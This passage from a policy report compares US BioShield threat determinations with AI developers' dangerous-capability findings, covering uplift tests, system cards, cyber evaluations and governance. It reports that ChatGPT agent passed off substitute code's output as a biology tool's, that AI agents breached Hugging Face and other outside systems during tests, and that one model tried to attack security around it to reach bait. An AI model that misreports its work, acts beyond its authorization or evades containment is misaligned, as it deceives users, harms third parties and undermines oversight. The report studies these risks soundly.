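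Manufacturing platforms, which use the same basic process for many products, could make such a plant more flexible. The best-known example is messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines. A company that can make one mRNA vaccine can make another largely by changing the genetic sequence. But in August 2025 HHS announced that it was winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, and would favor other technologies. HHS argued that these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Many vaccine scientists disputed this.

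A fast platform would be most valuable against a contagious disease that spreads for months, particularly an unexpected one. It would help much less after an anthrax attack, because all the victims may be exposed on the same morning and need treatment within days. A vaccine made in only 100 days would still come too late for most of them, so medicines for that kind of attack have to be stockpiled beforehand.

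## Findings that an AI model has a dangerous capability

Since 2025 the leading AI companies have announced that some of their models may be able to help people cause severe harm. A dangerous-capability finding is such a statement by a developer or public body, based on tests of the model. Like a material threat determination, it can come before anyone has caused the harm.

### How a finding is made

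The process starts with a capability threshold, a predefined level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets its own in a Responsible Scaling Policy. Publishing a threshold makes it harder for a company to decide later that a worrying test result was acceptable, although the company can still rewrite the policy.

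Many thresholds concern uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's chance of doing something, compared with the help that person could get elsewhere:

Uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 30% of people succeed at a task with the model and 20% succeed with only an internet search, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The figure depends on who is trying, because a model might help a graduate student a great deal and a beginner hardly at all. Companies rarely put a number in their thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is that a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and careful people could disagree about what counts as meaningful.

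Evaluators then test the model, often in a "helpful-only" version that the company has trained not to refuse requests. They use sets of questions, practical computer tasks and long sessions with experts. The results are a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone with better prompts, more time or extra tools might get better results. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that the model has an ability, while a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one.

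Finally, the company judges that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that the tests cannot rule it out. In the uncertain case, companies have generally applied the stronger safeguards.

### ChatGPT agent and biology

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that threshold. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each new one was slightly better. A company that waited for an obvious jump might not notice its models crossing the threshold in small steps.

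The test results were mixed:

| Test | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on problems in virus experiments | Above the human average | Average score of 40% |
| 108 questions on mistakes in laboratory protocols | Below the experts | Median expert score of 42% |
| Questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | Above most experts, below their consensus | 80th-percentile PhD score of 63%, consensus of 80% |

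SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, also gave the system ten very difficult questions that required finding obscure publications. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. On another task, it could not get a biological design tool to run, so it wrote substitute code and misrepresented the output as the tool's.

Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version. They thought it would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and the system made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. The evidence was therefore stronger for trained people than for the novices named in the threshold. OpenAI partly addressed this by also designing its safeguards against misuse by experts.

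The finding triggered several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse any help with weapons, and two automated monitors checked every conversation. The first detected content about biology, and the second classified answers as dangerous or safe. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second monitor flagged about 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

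OpenAI repeated the finding in almost the same words for gpt-5-thinking, a version of its next main model. *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, recommended the precautionary approach to other developers. The approach is reasonable when the burden of safeguards is much smaller than the harm a mistake would cause. However, the label "High" then covers both models that have shown the ability and models that might have it, so a reader can't judge the strength of the evidence from the label alone.

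### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people but not others and compare how often they succeed. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

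Of the participants with AI models, 5.2% (about four of 77) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five of 76) of those with only the internet. The measured uplift was therefore slightly negative, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this fell just short of statistical significance.

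The trial had too few successes to rule out uplift. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models had not substantially increased completion of the whole workflow, but might have helped modestly.

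The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology questions do not translate directly into laboratory success. Its results agree with what OpenAI's experts said about beginners that summer. They do not prove OpenAI wrong, because OpenAI had said only that it could not be confident the model fell short.

The participants used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. People also get better at using these systems with practice, so the result may be out of date for both reasons. A new trial would be more useful than another set of questions, but it would take months, and a company may release several models before it ends.

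### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which take rare expertise to design.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had conservatively put in that category. For a related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company acknowledged that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model had reached the threshold. The CB-1 finding for Opus 5.5 therefore depends partly on earlier precautionary findings. If the first of them was too cautious, the later ones may be too, although the newer models are also stronger.

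Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Experts who tested it found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on summaries of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without the right training did not notice. In Anthropic's view, a model with these weaknesses cannot replace a scarce human expert.

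Anthropic also judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. A model below the formal threshold can therefore still be dangerous when experts use it.

In its independent review of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on tests that people have to run. Such tests are probably the best available for a quality like scientific judgment, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

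The findings determine how much protection each model gets. For CB-1, Anthropic uses automated filters that try to detect and block requests for help with known weapons. It added broader filters to Opus 5.5 that also restrict some legitimate biology research, even though the model had not reached CB-2. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model with weaker research abilities, received only the narrower filters. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available with the full safeguards, and approved users can get the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, with safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

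### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model the company had designated Critical.

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

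- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

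In sessions with experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent, because the model did the dangerous thing against real software. However, the published examples cover few systems, and the first condition requires "many". OpenAI based its conclusion on its whole investigation, so outsiders cannot check all of it.

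OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters are meant to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

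OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical finding on September 3, the day the company released the model and two days after it announced the finding. A Critical finding therefore does not forbid release. OpenAI decided that the model was dangerous but that its own safeguards reduced the danger enough to release it. The company had a commercial reason to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient. It also had some commercial reason to advertise a powerful model, but the delays and restrictions worked against its commercial interests, so it is less likely that the finding was only publicity.

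### The simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test their cyber capability. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

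Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But even one success shows that the model can do the task, and an attacker can try many times.

The simulation was easier than most real attacks because it had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute's results therefore support a finding that a model can attack a weakly defended network on its own, but they provide little evidence about whether it can attack a well-defended one.

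### Real cyber incidents, and none known in biology

By the summer of 2026, AI models had breached real computer systems outside their tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

No criminal had asked for these attacks, so they show that models can break into real systems, and may do so without permission, but not how much a model helps a malicious user. OpenAI now treats misuse and unauthorized action as separate dangers. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a large training run until August 28. Astra was not involved in that incident, which OpenAI used to design a new test with bait that a model could reach only by attacking the security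 systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by unintended behavior from "very low" to "low".

Nobody has publicly reported a biological attack carried out with the help of an AI model, so the biology findings still come before any known harm. They are also harder to check than the cyber findings. A tester can run an attack program against a real browser and see within minutes whether it works, but no responsible laboratory would make a biological weapon to test a model's instructions. Evaluators have to rely on harmless substitutes, test questions and expert opinion, so they may remain uncertain about a model's biological capabilities long after they know whether it can carry out cyberattacks.

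### Who can make a binding finding

The companies made all the findings about ChatGPT agent, Opus 5.5 and Astra under their own policies. In late 2026, governments still had only patchy power to make such findings.

| Who decides | What they decide | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Director of the US National Security Agency | Whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | No, companies take part voluntarily |
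| US federal testing center | What a model can do in cyber, biology and chemistry | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | What a model can do | No |
| Developers under California law | Whether a model reaches the developer's own thresholds | Partly, since the developer must publish and follow its framework |

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest rule, which presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Once a model is classified, its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, and it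 can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

However, a European classification under the Act depends on whether a model's abilities match those of the most advanced models, not on whether it can help make a weapon. The amount of computing is a rough substitute for measuring those abilities. This makes the rule quick to apply, but it can include a large model with no special ability in biology and miss a smaller one that has it.

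In the United States, the nearest thing to an official finding comes from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It directs agencies to build a secret test of cyber ability and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are covered. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not require a license or advance approval, and this part of the order does not deal with biology.

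The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centers check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. These checks would take more time, but they seem worthwhile for a test that outsiders cannot examine.

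The main federal center for testing AI models, which has had several names, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current role as making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renewed earlier agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the center had by then completed more than 40 assessments but had no permanent basis in law.

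Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that nobody in the federal government or the companies has to act on CAISI's results. In 2026, the Commerce Department temporarily blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before, and its results apparently had little influence on the decision. Officials can therefore stop a model without a public finding about what it can do, so the company and everyone else must guess where the limit is.

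The UK institute has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, but it also has no direct power to regulate. Its influence comes from the quality of its tests and from its links to the rest of the British government.

California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, follow their published framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Under both laws, the developer still decides whether its model has a dangerous capability.

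## How far threat determinations are a model for findings about AI

When the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that an agent is a material threat, the government can start buying protection against it. An AI company that finds its model may be dangerous adds safeguards, but no public money becomes available to protect the people an attacker might harm. BioShield is therefore a natural place to look for ideas. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two kinds of finding, so the one here has not been tested by outside criticism.

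### Proposals that come close

*Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, from rebuilding.tech, recommends that Congress stop limiting the special reserve fund to agents with determinations, and that PHEMCE regularly look for defenses, other than medicines, that work against any germ. These changes would help against a germ designed with AI, because no determination would cover it when it appeared. But ending the limit would also remove the threat finding as a condition for spending, so the proposal is partly an argument against the BioShield model.

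The research organization RAND (2026) recommends nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, including controlled access to sensitive AI tools, wider screening of customers who order biological materials, and faster responses to outbreaks. Harvard's Belfer Center wants BARDA to support detection equipment. It also wants government-backed partnerships to secure factories for mRNA vaccines.

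To defend against cyberattacks, the Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) proposes a one-time $500 million program of matching credits for using advanced AI models to find and fix software flaws. The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, proposes a $250 million pilot to defend against "sleeper agents", AI models with hidden harmful behavior that appears only under certain conditions.

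These groups ask for the money directly. Under BioShield, a formal finding of danger comes first and makes the money available. None of the groups seems to have proposed this arrangement for AI.

### The two kinds of finding compared

| Feature | Material threat determination | Dangerous-capability finding |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | An agent that changes little over decades | A model that a newer one may replace within months |
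| Who judges | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Usually the developer |
| Whose intent matters | An attacker's, through the choice of a plausible scenario | A malicious user's, though a model can also do harm that nobody asked for |
| What experts can test | The agent in a laboratory, but not an attack on a city | The model itself, including attacks on real software, but not real biological weapons |
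| What the public sees | Often nothing, since the law requires notice only to Congress | Usually a summary from the developer |
| How it ends | No expiry date | Rarely with a formal decision, since attention moves to newer models |
| What it triggers | Possible purchases of protection | Safeguards, limited access or a delay |

The anthrax bacterium has changed little since Tom Ridge assessed it in 2004. Anthropic, by contrast, launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 and had a successor by September. An official who took a year to assess Fable 5 would have finished after most customers had switched to a newer model.

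*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) avoids part of this problem by proposing that rules cover large developers instead of particular models. Another solution is to make the finding about an ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, and then test each new model for it. Similarly, one DHS determination covers every radiological material.

A model becomes more like a germ if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy them and nobody can recall them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a fictional case in which a company's tests reveal that its model has a dangerous biological ability. The executives think the risks are overblown and plan to publish the weights, relying on the model's built-in safeguards. Users can often remove such safeguards. After publication, limiting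 access would achieve little, and protecting people would be the main option left. BioShield is therefore a better guide for models with published weights than for models that a company runs on its own computers.

Officials would still need to know how much an open model adds to what an attacker could already get from published genetic sequences and search tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls this the marginal risk, and warns against treating capability as intent or as proof that an attack is practical. DHS takes some account of intent and practicality when it asks intelligence officials to describe a plausible attack, but AI developers know much less than those officials about who wants to attack whom.

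Threat determinations and findings about AI have different gaps in their evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that judging biological risk from AI requires a sound account of how a model would increase the danger and a reliable way to test that account. DHS has a detailed scenario for each agent but cannot test it. An AI developer can run hundreds of tests, but a high score does not show that an attack would follow. The tests are also hard to compare, and the Paris Peace Forum (2026) observes that nobody can properly challenge findings about cyber abilities when each team uses its own tests, computing power and access to the model.

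A company that makes an anthrax vaccine gains financially when the government calls anthrax a threat, while an AI developer that calls its own model dangerous may have to delay it or turn away customers. If nobody corrects for these incentives, the likely mistakes are too many biodefense purchases and too few findings that AI models are dangerous.

Outside experts could correct for it, but the Washington security research group CNAS (2025) found that knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies. The Institute for Progress wants to give the federal testing center at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommended that the center lead tests of specialized biological AI tools and warned that proposed budget cuts threatened its work.

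The most important difference is in the consequences of a finding. If DHS wrongly finds that an agent is a threat, HHS may waste money on a drug, whereas a government that wrongly finds an AI model dangerous may take a useful product away from thousands of people and give an advantage to a competitor.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes how the government can control the release of AI models without a formal power to license them. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that officials had cleared a broad launch. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos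 may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to require disclosure, allow companies to go to court, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule a restriction. A material threat determination has few such protections, which is tolerable when it leads to a purchase, but a finding that led to a ban would need them.

### A finding in biology: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. The BioShield steps work fairly well for this finding, but they end up addressing the weapons rather than the model.

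The material threat would be the biological agent rather than the language model, because exposure to the agent is what makes people ill. Anthrax, plague and the other obvious candidates already have determinations, so a separate determination for Opus 5.5 would not let HHS spend any more money than it already can.

The AI model may change the likelihood of an attack, which the Secretary does not have to estimate. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the chance of an attack with Agent B over ten years was 0.2%, just below the 0.25% at which a $500 million drug would be worth its cost. If AI raised that chance by slightly more than a quarter, the drug would be worth buying. The AI finding therefore belongs in the terrorism risk assessments and in PHEMCE's priorities.

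The size of the increase is very uncertain. If we crudely assume that AI changes the chance of an attack in the same proportion as it changed novices' success in the 2025 laboratory trial (0.74 to 2.62 times), that chance would be between 0.15% and 0.52%, and the drug could fall on either side of the threshold. A later analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave the novices incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. This is a reason to expect newer models to help more if they make fewer mistakes.

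DHS and HHS could estimate the consequences with the methods they already use, although DHS might add smaller attacks by people with less training.

HHS would then decide whether the country needs anything new. For a known agent, it might need only more of an existing drug. But BioShield cannot buy some of the most useful protection, because it is not a drug, vaccine or device. For example, companies screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop customers from obtaining dangerous sequences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that they kept their function while most commercial screening programs missed them. Better screening would help against many agents, and it requires rules and software more than a stockpile.

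Restricting an AI model to hinder attackers may also slow scientists who are working on countermeasures, a drawback with no equivalent for smallpox. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) noted that the company did not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model.

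The BioShield process does not work for new weapons, which Anthropic's higher threshold covers. The Secretary would have no agent to name, DHS could not estimate how many people would be exposed, and HHS would not know what medicine to order. An essay in Lawfare on protein language models, AI systems that can design new proteins, points out that researchers often cannot tell whether a design is dangerous. It argues that the United States must therefore develop defenses faster than others can develop weapons. rebuilding.tech is right that spending on such defenses from the special reserve fund should not have to wait for a determination. Congress could set aside part of the fund for broad-spectrum drugs and other general defenses.

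### A finding in cyber: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. BioShield covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, so Congress would have to write a new law before the Secretary could make a similar finding.

The threat from AI is easier to describe than a biological threat. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) refers to the ability to find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. An official could turn this description into a threat finding, and testers could check most of it.

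Attackers' intent is also less speculative. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to attack 17 organizations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to estimate some probabilities from experience, but not the probability of a national disaster.

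No agency clearly has the role that HHS has in biology. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, could estimate how many computers a flaw exposes, but it would need help from other agencies to work out what happens to patients when a hospital's computers fail, or to customers when a bank's do.

Suppose a million computers run a program with a serious flaw. If owners install a software update that fixes the flaw on 60% of them before an attack, 400,000 remain exposed, compared with 100,000 if they update 90%. The speed of distribution matters as much as it does for antibiotics after an anthrax release, but it can change from month to month, so an estimate based on it would soon need revision.

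The necessary countermeasure would be the patch, and the work of finding the flaw and getting owners to install the fix. AI helps with this work. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from about 50 organizations to 200 on June 2. The dangerous product is therefore also one of the best tools for making the countermeasure, whereas smallpox virus has no comparable use outside a few laboratories.

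President Trump's order of the same day, published as Executive Order 14409, is closer to BioShield in this respect than in its rules on testing. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that checks flaws and coordinates patches, and CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered AI models where appropriate. However, the NSA director's finding that a model is covered releases no money for this work. The order only directs the budget office to look for existing grant programs that could pay for AI systems that detect flaws.

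A patch is in some ways better than a vaccine, because it costs almost nothing to copy and does not expire in storage. But nobody can stockpile a patch for a flaw that nobody has found, and publishing a patch can reveal the flaw to attackers before slower users have updated.

BioShield's argument about missing markets also applies only in part. A large software company has customers who expect it to fix its products, but a volunteer who maintains free software may have no budget, even if thousands of companies depend on the program. A small hospital may be unable to replace old equipment. Public money would do the most good for maintainers and hospitals like these.

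The break-even calculation also applies to the proposed $500 million in credits, leaving out the matching private money. To justify the credits by preventing one attack that would do $1 billion of damage, the chance of that attack without the program would have to exceed 50%. For an attack that would do $50 billion of damage, the threshold is 1%. This probably understates the program's value, because fixing flaws also prevents ordinary crimes that happen every week. An anthrax vaccine has very little everyday benefit.

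### Acting before a disaster

The best argument for copying BioShield is that officials could prepare without waiting for a catastrophe. RAND argues that some safeguards take years to build and test, so a government that waits until the risks are undeniable will have a dangerous gap in its defenses. The same reasoning led Congress to create Project BioShield, and it is convincing for anything that takes a long time to make.

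Two proposals before Congress in late 2026 would let the government act only at a later stage than a threat determination does. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let DHS order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The breach began in a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

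The other is a draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if officials could show a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need a federal judge's order. Smallpox would probably fail this test, because officials have no public evidence that a release is near.

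The draft is still not too strict, because stopping a company from selling its product should require stronger evidence than buying a vaccine. The case for early action supports early spending on protection, but only modest restrictions.

AI companies also make findings before a disaster, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent and Anthropic for Opus 5.5. A BioShield-style law would therefore add little if it only produced another early warning, but it would be useful if it required the government to act for the public once a company had given one.

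### Objections and replies

Leaving probability out of a finding is riskier for AI than for disease. Officials can list the most dangerous germs on a page, but a general-purpose model might contribute to hundreds of kinds of harm. If "may help" is enough for a finding, nearly every advanced model will eventually have one, and findings will no longer help anyone decide what to do.

One reply is to spend first on measures that are worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies this test to the risks of AI that automates its own development, and recommends measures with low costs or clear benefits whether the danger is large or small. Fixing software flaws easily meets the test. A large order for a drug against one unlikely agent may not, and officials should have to write down a rough probability before placing such an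 order. This reply works well for purchases but less well for restrictions, which usually burden the company or its users.

Secrecy is already a problem. The administration reportedly finished its framework for covered models in early August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Mondaq notes that the executive order contains no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive a model early. A Cato Institute analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware feared that officials could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that decisions about access are moving out of open politics more broadly.

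Some secrecy is still justified. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worried officials most. But officials can keep the questions secret and still publish the result, the date, the general type of ability and their degree of confidence. BioShield is a poor example here because DHS does not have to disclose even that it has made a determination.

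The lack of a rule for ending a determination would cause more trouble for AI than it does for anthrax. A model that looks exceptional in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028, and defenses against it may have improved. A finding that stayed in force could burden an old product while officials overlooked stronger ones. Having findings expire after, for example, 12 months would solve most of this problem, as long as officials could renew them. Contracts that a finding had made possible could continue after it expired, so suppliers would not lose their orders. Models with published weights are an exception to the case for expiry, because they remain available to attackers indefinitely.

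Speed is a harder problem, because the smallpox reassessment that DHS began in 2010 ran well into 2011, while the executive order gives the government at most 30 days of early access to a model. The two departments could save time by describing the dangerous ability and estimating its consequences once, in advance, and then checking each new model against that description within the 30 days. This would fail for abilities that nobody had foreseen, so officials would need a quicker procedure for them.

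Finally, there may be no product to buy. A guaranteed purchase makes sense only if the buyer can describe the finished product, which is possible for drugs, patches, detection equipment and perhaps screening software. A vaccine maker delivers doses that inspectors can count and test. Nobody can place a comparable order for protection against an AI agent that acts without permission, and the proposed work on sleeper agents is still research. Research grants and requirements on the developer are more suitable for dangers that come from the model's own behavior.

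### What could carry over

BioShield's division between threat and need is worth copying for AI. One body would decide whether an AI ability was dangerous, and another would decide whether the country needed a new defense, since existing ones might be enough. For the executive order's covered models, the NSA could judge the ability and CISA the need. Restrictions on the model should be a third decision with its own, higher standard, because a dangerous ability is easier to report early if the report does not automatically stop the work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly suggests that developers in a government-run AI project should have to report an ability well before it reaches the level that requires a pause.

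The duty to report to Congress could also carry over almost unchanged, though the executive order does not require such reports. Officials could promptly notify the relevant committees of each finding and send them a full list every year, as they do for material threats. The notice should have an unclassified version, as the House wanted for BioShield in 2003.

Tying money to a finding would need more care. Congress could set aside a fixed sum that becomes available when officials find both a threat and a need, and pay mostly for finished work, such as a fix for a serious flaw that an independent tester has confirmed. Paying per flaw would encourage people to report trivial ones, so the amount should depend on how much harm the fix prevents.

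The fund could also create a worse conflict of interest than the one with Emergent BioSolutions, which sold protection against anthrax but did not make anthrax. An AI company could develop the dangerous ability, supply much of the evidence for the finding, and then sell the government the model it needs for defense. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* reasonably argues that officials need a practical way to buy the best models before adversaries learn to use them. But a company that sells these models should not help decide whether the fund opens, and software maintainers should be able to spend the money on other tools or on people.

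All of this would require legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety rules, with some Republican support, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House. The reporting duty would be the easiest part to pass separately, since it needs no new fund and does not stop any company from releasing a model.
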